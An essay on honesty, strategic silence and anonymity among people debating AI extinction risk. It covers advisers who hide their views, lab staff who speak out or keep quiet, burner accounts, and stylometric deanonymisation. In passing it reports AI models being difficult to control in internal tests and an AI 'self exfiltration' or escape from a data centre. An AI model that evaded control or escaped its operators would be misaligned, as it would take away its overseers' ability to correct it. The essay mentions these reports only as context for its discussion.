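A commenter on *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), an essay by Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, had talked to people in policy jobs while evaluating grants. The commenter guessed that many of them argued for regulation by pointing to AI-designed bioweapons, a danger they sincerely thought was real, but worried more about AI taking over. In the commenter's view, they left that out because legislators would find it harder to take seriously.

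Suppose such a researcher is advising a senator on a bill. She puts the chance of an AI-aided epidemic that kills millions at 3% and the chance of human extinction from AI at 30%, but mentions only the epidemic. To find out whether fear explains this, imagine that she retires the day after the meeting. A reputation as a crank would then do her no harm, but the bill would still face a vote. If she would still leave out extinction, her silence is strategic. Real motives are often mixed, because losing the credibility needed to pass the bill would also damage her career.

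She has not lied so far, but she would be lying if the senator asked whether epidemics were her greatest worry and she said yes. The commenter made the same distinction, and suspected that some policy staff would lie if someone asked them directly.

An evasive answer is harder to judge. In 2023 Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny said he didn't know, called the question really difficult, and recommended outside tests and controls on the supply of computing power. Someone in the same thread thought this misrepresented what Matheny believed. Another thought it was an exaggeration to call "I don't know" a lie. A person whose p(doom) is anywhere from 2% to 50% can honestly say she doesn't know, but the senator would have learned much more from hearing the range.

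A milder argument can also fail to achieve its purpose. A senator who hears only about epidemics may write a law that makes AI models refuse questions about pathogens and makes DNA suppliers screen their orders. Neither measure would do much about a system that escapes human control. A law that required outside tests and strong security for powerful models might reduce both dangers. The researcher's silence therefore makes sense only if the measures she can win with the milder argument also reduce the danger she leaves out.

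### The charge of dishonesty

Leahy and Alfour, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, had heard safety researchers, investors and politicians argue for restraint in what one demands. The usual argument was that stopping progress towards AGI would be best but is infeasible, and that anyone who demands it will lose credibility on the things that are feasible. People should therefore be tactical, the argument went, while avoiding outright lies.

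They called this lying anyway, because in their view people lie whenever they hide their beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things", whatever their intentions. They also complained that so many people kept quiet that those who openly wanted a halt looked like a fringe, and opponents told them that most of the AI safety field disagreed with them. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a lab promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. They thought many safety researchers praised these policies loudly while privately believing that a saner world would stop. They singled out Paul Christiano, whose ideas had shaped the policies, for "the loudest silence".

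Christiano replied that he did not think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly, politically difficult, and likely to need clearer evidence of danger. Another commenter said that many of the others accused thought regulation short of a halt could bring the risk below 10%, so they did not hold the belief that Leahy and Alfour accused them of hiding.

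Other replies challenged the definition. One reader compared the researchers to someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it is more likely to pass. This is honest as long as she doesn't deny preferring $20. The comparison shows that backing a second-best policy isn't dishonest in itself. It is a weaker defense of the Alignment Research Center, which promoted scaling policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. As another commenter objected, the phrase suggests that a moratorium is unreasonable, a claim the center had not argued for.

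Somebody else pointed out that he takes iron supplements once a week and rarely mentions it, so most people he meets wrongly assume that he doesn't. Nobody would call him a liar for that. A misleading omission is blameworthy only when listeners have reason to expect the information. By that standard, the researcher with a p(doom) of 30% need not mention extinction at a hearing on biological weapons unless the senator has asked her to describe the dangers of AI.

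*On lies and liars*, a reply to the critics by one of the essay's two authors, defines a lie as "anti-information", meaning any statement or omission that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. It also accepts that people can lie by accident, and that some lies are justified, such as lying to a murderer who asks where your friend is. This weakens the original accusation, because calling an adviser's silence a lie then does not settle whether she was wrong to keep quiet. One still has to ask what her silence achieved.

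### Soares's case for courage

Nate Soares argued in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) that deliberately stating a milder view achieves very little. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, and he published the piece while promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. By courage he means saying plainly what one thinks the real problem is, which one can do politely.

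Soares thinks people notice embarrassment, so an adviser who talks about extinction as if it were shameful teaches her audience to treat it that way. He also thinks advisers underestimate officials. At a dinner with an elected official, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest thing anyone said was that future AIs might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe humanity out, perhaps starting in as little as three years. Finally, Soares thinks mild proposals make people suspicious, because a listener who hears that everyone might die will wonder why the speaker is only asking for an annual report. He concludes that plain statements persuade better and that timid ones have probably done harm.

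The dinner is a single case, and it supports only the premise about officials. The official already believed in the danger, so the story doesn't show whether plain speaking would have persuaded someone who didn't.

Most of Soares's other evidence is advance praise for the book. By his recollection, he and Yudkowsky approached seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People they had a slight personal connection to, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, mostly responded well too. Soares acknowledges that few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and that most people who work in AI and most elected officials declined to comment.

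Five out of seven is an impressive result for a book with that title. But someone can endorse a warning as important without accepting its conclusion, and Soares had no milder book to show the same readers. The members of Congress who praised the book in private but would not in public apparently thought their voters or colleagues were less ready for it than Soares believed.

Soares's dispute with a friend about SB 1047 shows how little political events can settle the question. The Californian bill would have more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The friend, who had helped draft it, thought a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill had failed to convey the danger, since politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance were still describing AI regulation as a gift to China or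 to the largest companies. Soares conceded that the evidence fitted both views. The book's endorsements later surprised his friend, who still doubted that a blunter bill would have worked in 2023.

An invented example shows what someone choosing between a blunt proposal and a mild one would need to know. Suppose a blunt bill has a 5% chance of becoming law and would cut the risk of catastrophe by four percentage points, while a mild bill has a 40% chance and would cut it by half a point. Each bill reduces the expected risk by 0.2 points. If the blunt bill's chance is 10%, it reduces expected risk twice as much as the mild one, and if its chance is 2%, less than half as much. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely. The calculation also leaves out the effect on later debates. Legislators might learn something from a failed bill about extinction, or it might lead them to dismiss the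 next one. Policy staff call the second effect "poisoning the well", and concern about it leads some of them to discourage newcomers from speaking bluntly, so one adviser's tactics can put pressure on others.

One commenter had a narrower objection to Soares's advice about manner. The commenter agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but thought it a mistake to treat a contentious belief as obvious, because listeners may feel that the speaker takes them for idiots. Another agreed with Soares about confidence but did not believe the claim in his book's title. Speaking plainly doesn't require a high p(doom). Someone who puts the risk at 5% can say so without embarrassment, and would misrepresent her view if she stated Soares's conclusion as her own to sound brave.

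### Tests of what persuades the public

In experiments on AI messages, topics other than extinction usually work better. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The paper suggests that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

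A larger trial had a similar result. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the British organisation Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. It measured how willing they were to act after reading about different AI harms. Extinction scored lowest, at 14 out of 100.

Campaigners are already acting on this kind of finding. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer, in *The AI safety movement needs normies*, that people are feeling everyday grievances now, but that this "doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet", the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Trippenbach and colleagues essentially recommend strategic restraint, since they believe AI could cause human extinction but want campaigns about everyday harms to build public demand for rules that would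 also reduce that risk.

Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups that heard about both kinds of harm. The researchers had planned to start with people's current worries, move on to catastrophe, and finish with regulation. They found that they also needed a real case of harm to make catastrophe plausible, and the story of the Hugging Face breach helped considerably. The story also prompted participants to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, though this may be partly because the script included a line acknowledging that AI risk sounds like Hollywood. A message that did poorly in 2025 might therefore do better now that there is a real incident to cite.

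These results count against opening a public campaign with extinction, but they are weaker evidence against Soares's position. Trippenbach and colleagues and Social Change Lab compared subjects, such as jobs and extinction, rather than frank and hedged accounts of the same danger. Both studies were also about mobilising ordinary people, and an official who doesn't feel moved to join a protest may still change her mind about a bill. For a fairer test, researchers could randomly assign legislative staff to hear the same expert either state her full view or discuss only weapons. A month later, they could ask the staff what they thought of the expert and which policies they supported.

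### Arguing inside the lab

*Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), a LessWrong post by Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau, extended the dispute to the labs' own employees. Bagiński and Buteau ask those who would prefer an international ban on AGI to the current race to say so publicly, even if they keep their jobs. They ask influential staff to make sure that colleagues can do this without official retaliation, and they urge the AI safety community to be "deeply skeptical of the motives" of people who join a lab and say nothing. They argue that governments are unlikely to coordinate on a halt while nobody knows how many experts would support one.

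Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had signed the Right to Warn letter, refused to call publicly for a ban. He thought a ban was politically unrealistic and would probably work badly. If he did call for one, he expected that either nobody would notice or people inside the company would, and he would lose influence there. To change a lab's culture, he recommended writing an internal memo or posting the most convincing examples of frightening AI behaviour in popular staff channels, which would reach the colleagues who mattered without creating a public relations problem. He feared that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as "radical troublemakers", though he was not worried that anyone would be fired for one public statement.

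Large companies let employees speak to the media only if they trust them to avoid damaging headlines, Nanda said, and press offices often have the right to edit podcasts. An employee may say "self exfiltration" where a blunter person would say that the AI escaped from the data centre. Nanda admitted that anyone who assumed he was fully speaking his mind in his recent interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, might draw some incorrect inferences. He considered this a real drawback, but one worth accepting.

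In a long argument with Nanda, Soares agreed that a little-known researcher could probably achieve more by changing opinion inside the lab. But he thought researchers who would rather the whole race stopped should mention it in passing when they appear on podcasts. Otherwise, listeners hear cheerful talk about technical progress and assume that the scientists have things under control. If a company withdrew a researcher's permission to speak over such a remark, Soares thought she should consider leaving. Nanda replied that press officers are paid to avoid trouble, and that their caution is little evidence of how the rest of a large company makes decisions.

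Nanda's stated reason is strategic, but the retirement test cannot confirm it, because his plan works only while he keeps his position. Others in the thread described something closer to fear. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a "vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly, even when he hardly minded whether he stayed at OpenAI. He often could not name anything concrete worth fearing, which fits Penney's theory better than Schauer's. In a conversation that Buteau reconstructed from several private ones, a friend says he would lose face with his colleagues, and perhaps his job, if he spoke out.

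One Anthropic employee wrote that a global moratorium lasting decades would be a substantial improvement on the status quo. The employee regularly said such things at work and did not find that it caused much trouble, but expected other labs to be different. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, later warned of extinction under his own name.

Nanda also doubted that even 50 of the labs' thousands of employees would publicly ask for every lab, including their own, to be shut down. Ten months later, more than a thousand signed the letter on pacing. They were asking for less than a ban, so this doesn't refute him, but it weakens his argument that public statements by staff would add only a few voices.

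The proposal to distrust people who stay silent could lead some people to misstate their views. One commenter predicted that it would soon create peer pressure to make extreme statements. Bagiński and Buteau addressed only people who already wanted a ban, and Buteau denied that he was threatening anyone. But a researcher who opposes a ban and wants to keep her friends' respect could find it easier to endorse one than to explain her objections. Her public statement would then be preference falsification.

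### Ideas too dangerous to publish

Some researchers keep quiet to avoid giving others dangerous knowledge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it explicitly decided to publish. It worried that insights into making AI controllable might also help others build powerful AI sooner.

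MIRI's leaders kept saying publicly that AI might kill everyone, so the policy concealed research but not their opinion of the risk. The case for the policy is strongest if far more people and money go into building powerful AI than into making it safe, because most readers of a useful result would then use it to build powerful AI. But outsiders cannot find mistakes in work they never see, and other safety researchers cannot build on it. If a forecaster says her best reasons are too dangerous to publish, sceptics have to trust that she has good ones.

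A researcher can often publish a conclusion without the dangerous details. For example, a biologist can report that a model gave useful help with a dangerous pathogen, and show the details only to officials and a few independent experts. This is harder when the argument itself is dangerous, such as when it describes a new method for training more capable models.

### Changing words to suit a government

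In March 2025 *WIRED* reported that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had revised its agreement with outside researchers who worked with the US AI Safety Institute. NIST dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them, and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". That June the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

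A researcher who wants to keep working with such a body may start writing "security" or "reliability" where she used to write "safety". This changes only her wording if her report still says that a model might evade human control. If she also drops that finding, she has changed her message, and the retirement test can help show whether she did it to protect the project or herself. A reader who sees only the final report cannot tell what she changed, so it is worth comparing the report with her earlier drafts and papers.

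A writer can have an honest reason to abandon the term "AI safety". A commenter on *Public-facing censorship is safety theater*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argued that some of the public associate it with automated partisan censorship, while many researchers use it to mean preventing extinction. A new term may be more accurate for an audience that misunderstands the old one. But "security" usually suggests protection against thieves and hostile states, so using it can hide the worry that the AI system itself might be the adversary.

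### Sceptics who hold back

People who think extinction talk is overblown may also hold back their views. A hypothetical researcher studies biased hiring software and puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.1%. Her government has just set up an AI office, largely because ministers fear superintelligence, and the office has begun to fund work like hers. If she tells the ministers that their fear is baseless, they may lose interest in AI. She therefore talks about testing and accountability, which would help with both bias and catastrophic risk, and keeps her estimate to herself, as the adviser on bioweapons does despite holding the opposite belief.

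Another sceptic may want to avoid a quarrel. He attends the same conferences and has the same co-authors as people who expect catastrophe, and he thinks a public argument would take a year and change no one's mind. Avoiding the quarrel is restraint if he does it to protect a joint project, but ordinary self-censorship if he does it to avoid his colleagues' disapproval.

Sceptics who stay silent are hard to document because the ones on record are those who spoke. Several commented openly under Bagiński and Buteau's post. An OpenAI employee wrote that the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering humanity in the next few decades were tiny, and that he felt good about accelerating the company's work. He opposed a pause, though he would support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance. Another commenter opposed both a ban and a pause but defended an OpenAI colleague's right to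 call for an end to the race. These two disagreed with a forum post but broadly agreed with their industry, so their openness is weak evidence of how freely a sceptic would speak when their grant or closest colleagues depend on the opposite view.

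## What anonymous and pseudonymous speech keeps and gives up

A researcher who wants to state her views on AI risk in full, but fears the consequences, can do so without giving her name. Readers then lose a way to find out whether she knows the subject, what she stands to gain, and whether she has been right before. Anonymous speech has no name or lasting identity attached. A pseudonym is an invented name that a writer keeps using, so it can earn a reputation of its own. People in the debate about AI risk use both, along with three arrangements in which somebody else knows who is speaking.

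| Form | What a reader can check | What protects the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| One-off anonymous post, often from a "burner" account opened for the purpose | The argument and any public evidence it cites. The writer's job, expertise and interests are only claims, and she has no past record. | Strong protection, unless the details or the style give her away |
| Lasting pseudonym | The past record, which also gives some idea of the writer's expertise. Her job and interests usually remain unknown. | Good protection at first, but every post adds clues |
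| Source whose identity a journalist has checked | The reporter's short description of the source's job. Readers seldom learn the source's expertise, interests or past record. | The reporter's promise, which helps less if few people had the information |
| Unnamed signature on an open letter | The letter, the people who signed by name, and the organisers' word that the unnamed signatory has the stated job. Her expertise, interests and record stay hidden. | Strong protection, because she writes nothing distinctive, but the organisers may keep a list |
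| Pseudonym whose owner is widely known | Job, expertise, interests and record, almost as well as for a real name | Some protection from strangers and search engines, but little from an employer |

The safest form of anonymity depends on whom the speaker fears. A pseudonym that her manager knows about can keep abusive strangers away from her home, but it won't protect her job. If she tells a reporter about a test that only twelve people at the company saw, the company can narrow its search to those twelve even if the reporter keeps her name secret.

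Readers of the Right to Warn letter knew only that its six unnamed signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal, would make such signatures easier to trust. Lab employees would pledge to stop advancing AI capabilities if enough others did too. They would sign with their real names and prove where they worked, but until the condition was met, the organisers would publish only a tally for each company, without naming the company. Outsiders would know how many verified employees had signed, but the employees would have to trust the organisers to keep their names from employers who would want them.

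### Arguments and inside information

*The Ethics of Posting* appeared in 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, whose users try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, and often work on AI risk. It argues that a writer's identity hardly matters when readers can check the argument. Its example is a mathematical proof that someone posted on the message board 4chan during a discussion of anime. Mathematicians accepted the proof and credited an anonymous poster. Identity matters more when a writer claims expertise, and most of all when she reports what happens inside an organisation, because readers then need to know how she found out.

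Anonymity can even improve how an argument is received, because readers cannot defer to a famous professor or dismiss a student if they don't know which of them is writing. It also lets a junior researcher point out an error in the work of someone who may one day decide whether to hire her.

Many statements about AI risk combine an argument with inside information. In September 2023, during a week of forum posts about pausing AI, someone using the name AnonResearcherMajorAILab argued that a pause should begin only when tests showed that a model was dangerously capable. The writer also opposed public pressure campaigns, arguing that they would push labs towards safety work that only looks good. Anyone could assess those arguments without knowing who made them.

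Other remarks depended on the username being true. The writer said that when choosing some of their public statements, labs already considered how people worried about AI would react. The writer also predicted that under public pressure, safety staff would have to censor themselves even among colleagues, for fear of leaks. David Manheim, who had argued for a pause, apparently believed the username, and replied that it was good to hear that people at the labs took the matter seriously. The debate's organisers may have known who the writer was, but ordinary readers could not check.

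The username revealed a conflict of interest, since a lab employee has an obvious reason to prefer a pause that starts later, but it did not name the lab. The writer was glad that activists had protested against Meta, because earlier protests had targeted the most safety-conscious companies. If the writer worked for one of those companies, readers who knew that would have given the opinion less weight.

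### The Omega critiques

Also in 2023, two people writing as "Omega" published long critiques of Redwood Research and Conjecture, in a series on AI safety organisations that had received more than $10 million a year. They said one of them was a safety researcher with over four years' experience and the other a non-technical member of the effective altruism community. They wrote that signing the critiques would have been professionally unwise, and that readers should not assume they had nothing to gain.

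Readers could check much of what Omega wrote. The critique of Conjecture called its research low-quality and cited specific publications, which anyone with the right training could read. Omega also wrote that Redwood had received far more funding than any other nonprofit lab supported by Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder of AI safety work. A commenter pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million while it was still a nonprofit. That was 50% more than Redwood's total.

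Nobody could do the same with Omega's allegation that Conjecture had misrepresented itself to people in government, because the authors, their sources and the officials concerned were all anonymous. One reader thought Omega was acting in good faith but noted that readers could not give the allegation more weight because of any trust the authors had earned under their own names. Omega had shown Conjecture a draft and acknowledged that the company would find it hard to answer a charge without details. The best argument against anonymous accusations is that an accuser who is wrong loses nothing, while the accused risks their reputation and has nothing specific to refute.

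In a rebuttal, an anonymous critic soon demanded that Omega disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest, and suggested that a small panel of trusted people from different organisations could examine these in private. The critic denied working for or funding Redwood, Conjecture or Anthropic, but readers could not verify that either. A commenter said that if someone needed a burner account just to criticise a pseudonymous one, people must be more frightened than he had thought. The critic saw no inconsistency and offered to undergo the same checks.

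The Omega pseudonym was in use long enough for its authors to earn some trust. They corrected their posts, kept a log of the changes and answered critics at length. In *Omega's Shortform*, a reader who strongly disagreed with both critiques thanked them for the effort and offered to help with later ones. Using a pseudonym did not protect them from distress. One of the authors wrote that commenters seemed to forget that there were human beings behind the account, and might have phrased their comments differently if they had known who they were.

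### Insiders, real and supposed

"Roon" is the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee with a large following on X. Many people in the industry know who Roon is, so the name offers little protection from OpenAI, but it still has uses. In *Good Reasons for Alts*, the blogger jefftk (2024) mentions keeping political opinions separate from work, and condemns using extra accounts to evade a ban or fake support for an idea.

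Readers know that Roon works at OpenAI, so they can allow for an employee's interests and give some weight to an employee's knowledge. But Roon's posts are poor evidence of what staff would say if their employer couldn't identify them. It is also easy to read too much into the posts. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, describes researchers as optimistic in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach became public, and mentions a poll in which Roon asked whether AI models were better or worse aligned than a year earlier. Anyone on X can vote in such a poll, so readers can't infer from Roon's job who the voters were.

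Accelerationists also built much of their movement under pseudonyms. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord set out its principles in 2022. Beff Jezos argued against any slowdown, and until *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon the following year, most of his readers could not have known that he had founded a start-up that designs AI hardware. Readers would have wanted to know about his financial interest, even though it doesn't refute his arguments. A pseudonym can also protect an accelerationist who works at a lab that stresses caution.

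Some accounts have gained large audiences by hinting at inside knowledge that they may not have had. In September 2023, an account called Jimmy Apples announced that artificial general intelligence had been "achieved internally", apparently at OpenAI. Sam Altman repeated the phrase on Reddit, then said he was joking. In August 2024, an account covered in strawberry symbols, after the reported codename of an OpenAI project, repeatedly hinted at what the company was about to release. Altman replied "amazing tbh" to one of the posts, which some readers took as confirmation. The account's owner had promised a major launch for 13 August, but OpenAI published only a coding benchmark that day. Neither account's owner has shown that they worked at OpenAI.

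A few correct predictions do not prove that someone is an insider. Suppose 1,000 accounts each guess at random which of the next ten weeks will bring a new model. About 100 will be right. If those 100 guess again for the next model, about ten will be right twice, and readers will remember those ten. A pseudonym's record is useful only if it includes the failed predictions, which the owner can delete.

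### The dispute over burner accounts

By February 2023, burner accounts had become so common on the Effective Altruism Forum that one user found ten in about five minutes, including Burner1989 and Sick_of_this. People were using them to criticise funders and each other, three months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism. *The number of burner accounts is too damn high*, the post that set off the dispute over them, called the accounts a sign that the community was failing at something. It argued that if their owners were responding rationally to their environment, somebody should fix the environment.

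Some commenters thought the accounts were spreading a fear of speaking openly while appearing to confirm that it was justified. One described an information cascade in which someone claims that critics suffer for speaking out, others therefore criticise anonymously, and their anonymity makes the original claim look true. Another suspected that people who merely fear embarrassment say they fear for their careers because that gets more sympathy. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research said that people's wish to be anonymous was not strong evidence that they needed to be.

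Shlegeris's point is about probabilities. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that funders often punish critics. She puts the chance of seeing many burner accounts at 80% if funders do this and 60% if they don't, since people on the internet like to hide their identities anyway. Seeing many burner accounts should then raise her estimate only to about 36%. To raise it much further, she would have to believe that such accounts are rare where critics are safe.

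Other users gave concrete reasons for hiding their identities. *Why People Use Burner Accounts* came from someone who worked for an organisation that received much of its money from Open Philanthropy, and who believed that some groups in the field kept blacklists. This person thought that signing a question about a grant wasn't worth even a small chance of the organisation losing its funding. Another anonymous user reported that an influential figure had explicitly refused to support a project because of the user's opinions. Neither account was detailed enough to check, and more detail might have identified the writers.

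Several people feared outsiders more than the community. One was happy to share the same views at a local meeting but did not want journalists to find them. Others worked in fields where an old forum post could hurt them. No promise from an AI safety funder would have persuaded these people to use their names.

There was also evidence that critics could be paid for their criticism. A philosopher who had doubted funders' assurances had received tens of thousands of dollars from the charity evaluator GiveWell for a critique of its work. He saw no contradiction, because a funder can reward some critics and punish others. Another commenter thought the kind of criticism mattered, since correcting a charity's statistics is technical help but asking why a grantmaker's friends receive so much money is an accusation.

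*Why People Use Burner Accounts* also shows how an anonymous claim can go wrong. It said that a conference called Future Forum had gone into debt and that funders had apparently bailed it out afterwards, perhaps because they were on good terms with the organisers. The lead organiser replied under his own name that he had received approval for three grants, and gave the dates. The last was 18 July 2022, more than two weeks before the conference opened. The writer withdrew the claim, but readers got the correction only because people with reputations at stake took the trouble to answer an anonymous writer who hadn't taken that risk.

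One user proposed testing whether critics lose grant money by writing a real grant application, asking grantmakers how much they would give, publishing the harshest sincere criticism of them possible, and then applying. Someone pointed out that the grantmakers could now read about the plan and would recognise the criticism as a test. The user conceded that they should perhaps have proposed it from a burner account.

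*The Ethics of Posting* raised a different problem, that one person can pose as many. Its author knew of two people who had been caught running several accounts in campaigns against institutions they disliked, and suspected, without figures to support it, that a large share of the recent accusations came from very few people. This is possible even if most people who use burner accounts are honest. If nine honest people open one account each and a dishonest tenth person opens eleven, the tenth person controls 55% of the accounts.

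The author advised against making any accusation from a burner account. A commenter objected that an anonymous post can start an investigation. Two people who have each seen a powerful man do something odd may read the post, realise that they saw part of a pattern and speak up, and someone respected may then look into it. The author asked for an example. Another commenter cited a man who had lost his place in a community after anonymous accounts of his behaviour appeared, but the author replied that insiders had known who wrote them. In the author's experience, complaining privately to trusted people had worked better.

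Most of the participants could have agreed on a compromise in which a trusted third party would learn the poster's identity under a confidentiality agreement and confirm relevant facts, such as where she had worked. At least one user volunteered for the job. Sarah Levin, who wrote *The Ethics of Posting* under that pseudonym, thought a lasting pseudonym was enough for general discussion, because its owner has a reputation to protect, even if that reputation is worth less than the one attached to her legal name.

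The dispute did not establish how dangerous it was to sign criticism, because nobody in it had data on what happened to critics who used their names. But people may stay anonymous even when the danger is slight, because most gain little by signing. Suppose a researcher hopes for a $50,000 grant and sees a 1% chance that a signed post will cost her the money, an expected loss of $500. If her name would make the post only a little more persuasive, she may reasonably post anonymously. A forum could therefore have many burner accounts even if its funders punished only one critic in a hundred.

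### Real names and the quality of comments

Websites have tried to improve discussion by making people use their real names. Arthur Santana (2014) compared 450 anonymous comments about immigration with 450 signed ones on American newspaper sites. He classed 53% of the anonymous comments as uncivil, against 29% of the signed ones. But each newspaper had chosen its own rule on names, so the two groups of readers may have differed in other ways.

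From 2007, South Korea's real-name rule required large websites to verify the identity of anyone who posted, although users could still display a nickname. According to the country's communications regulator, malicious comments made up 13.9% of the total that year, and the share fell by only 0.9 percentage points the following year. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012.

Katja Rost, Lea Stahel and Bruno Frey (2016) studied 532,197 comments on a German petition site and found that commenters who gave their names were more aggressive than those who did not. They argued that people who attack someone for a cause believe they are upholding a moral standard, so they don't want to hide. Much of the hostility in the debate about AI risk comes from people who believe this about themselves.

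Alfred Moore and colleagues (2021) compared comments on the *Huffington Post* under three sets of rules. At first, users could open as many accounts as they liked. From December 2013 they had to verify their accounts through Facebook but could keep a pseudonym, and from the middle of 2014 they had to comment under their Facebook names. The researchers used software to score about 45 million comments for the complexity of their reasoning, based on their wording. Scores rose when the site introduced lasting pseudonyms and fell when it switched to real names, though they stayed above their original level.

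If the same holds for debate about AI, a forum would do best to verify each user and let her keep a single pseudonym. This would stop one person from posing as twenty, and a junior researcher could still disagree with her funder. But the forum would hold a list of names that someone could steal or demand in court. The studies also measured manners and style of reasoning, not whether the comments were true, and they could not count what people with jobs to lose had decided not to post.

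### What "many employees" can mean

Unnamed lab employees reach their largest audience through journalists. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills's "more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates" said the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests.

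A professional reporter has presumably checked who her sources are, so they are much more likely to have inside knowledge than the owner of the strawberry account was. Two dozen people are also harder to explain away than one person with a grudge. In their replies, the companies did not dispute that the debate was taking place. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

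Readers cannot infer what share of the staff is worried. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and Mills does not say how many. She also does not say how the rest were split between OpenAI and Anthropic, or between safety teams and other departments. "Many employees" is the sources' description of their colleagues' opinions, not a count of employees who told Axios they held that view. If 20 of the sources were employees and the companies had 10,000 staff between them, Axios would have heard from 0.2% of the staff. A firmer number is the 394 OpenAI employees who signed July's letter on pacing, although they asked for something milder.

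Some sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The article's headline described the models as "too powerful to ever release", a stronger claim than the first group would make. Readers also know nothing about each source's motives. An employee with shares might want investors to hear that her company has very powerful unreleased models, while a colleague might be trying to win an argument with management.

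The wording grew stronger as other outlets repeated the story. Mills wrote that "multiple" employees of frontier companies, which could mean three people, felt executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. Later that day, Farrell (2026), in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*, attributed the complaint to "many" of the anonymous sources and added that employees had been "butting heads" with executives.

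### Two counts of anonymous whistleblowers

The whistleblower advice group AIWI selected 30 anonymous disclosures about AI from March 2025 to February 2026, and classed 16 of them as related to AI safety. It noted that this single year had produced more anonymous cases than the named cases it had documented over nearly a decade. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 whistleblowers from 15 industries, in cases from 1978 to 2020. Only four of them (13%) had sought anonymity.

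These figures don't show that AI insiders hide their names far more often than other whistleblowers do. AIWI chose its 30 cases because they were anonymous, so about 100% of them would be anonymous however AI insiders usually behave. Beri and Baker drew theirs at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and an advocacy group, the Government Accountability Project. People rarely become famous whistleblowers if nobody knows who they are, and Beri and Baker attribute the low share of anonymous cases in their sample largely to this bias.

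A single industry could produce both results. Suppose its employees make 100 disclosures, 80 of them anonymous. Someone who collects only anonymous cases could find all 80. Someone who compiles a list of famous whistleblowers might include 13 of the 20 named people and two of the anonymous ones. About 13% of the people on that list would be anonymous, compared with 80% across all the disclosures.

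The two groups also counted different things. Beri and Baker counted individuals who exposed wrongdoing, while AIWI counted news stories, and a single story might draw on more than 30 people. Some of these sources were not lab insiders, including senior government officials in a story about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. AIWI's 16 safety cases also cover much more than catastrophic risk, including delays to OpenAI's data centres and sexual chatbot conversations with children. In one of the cases closest to AI risk, eight people told the *Financial Times* in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests of its leading models from months to days.

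Beri and Baker's cases are more useful for learning what happens to whistleblowers afterwards. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, though a list of famous cases may overstate that too. All four who sought anonymity got it at first, but two later lost it. Some whistleblowers may give their names deliberately, because the public is likely to notice if an employer punishes a well-known critic. That works best for someone whose story the press already wants, which most lab employees cannot count on.

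To compare AI with other industries, a researcher could collect all the news reports from one year in which staff raised concerns about an AI lab or, say, a drug company, and count how many of the staff gave their names. The count would miss staff who reported their concerns privately to a regulator.

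## How hidden authors are identified

Writing style, facts mentioned across many posts, or a record of who opened a document can reveal who wrote an anonymous text. Identifying an anonymous writer, or deanonymisation, used to take a skilled investigator hours, so most anonymous writers were safe unless they had a determined enemy. AI models can now do much of the work in minutes for a few dollars.

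Stylometry is the statistical analysis of writing style. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012) gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which different people use in different proportions. One such habit reveals little, but hundreds together can distinguish a writer from thousands of others. Investigators can use these methods to identify who wrote an anonymous threat, as Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016) point out, and anyone else can use them to link accounts that a person wanted to keep separate.

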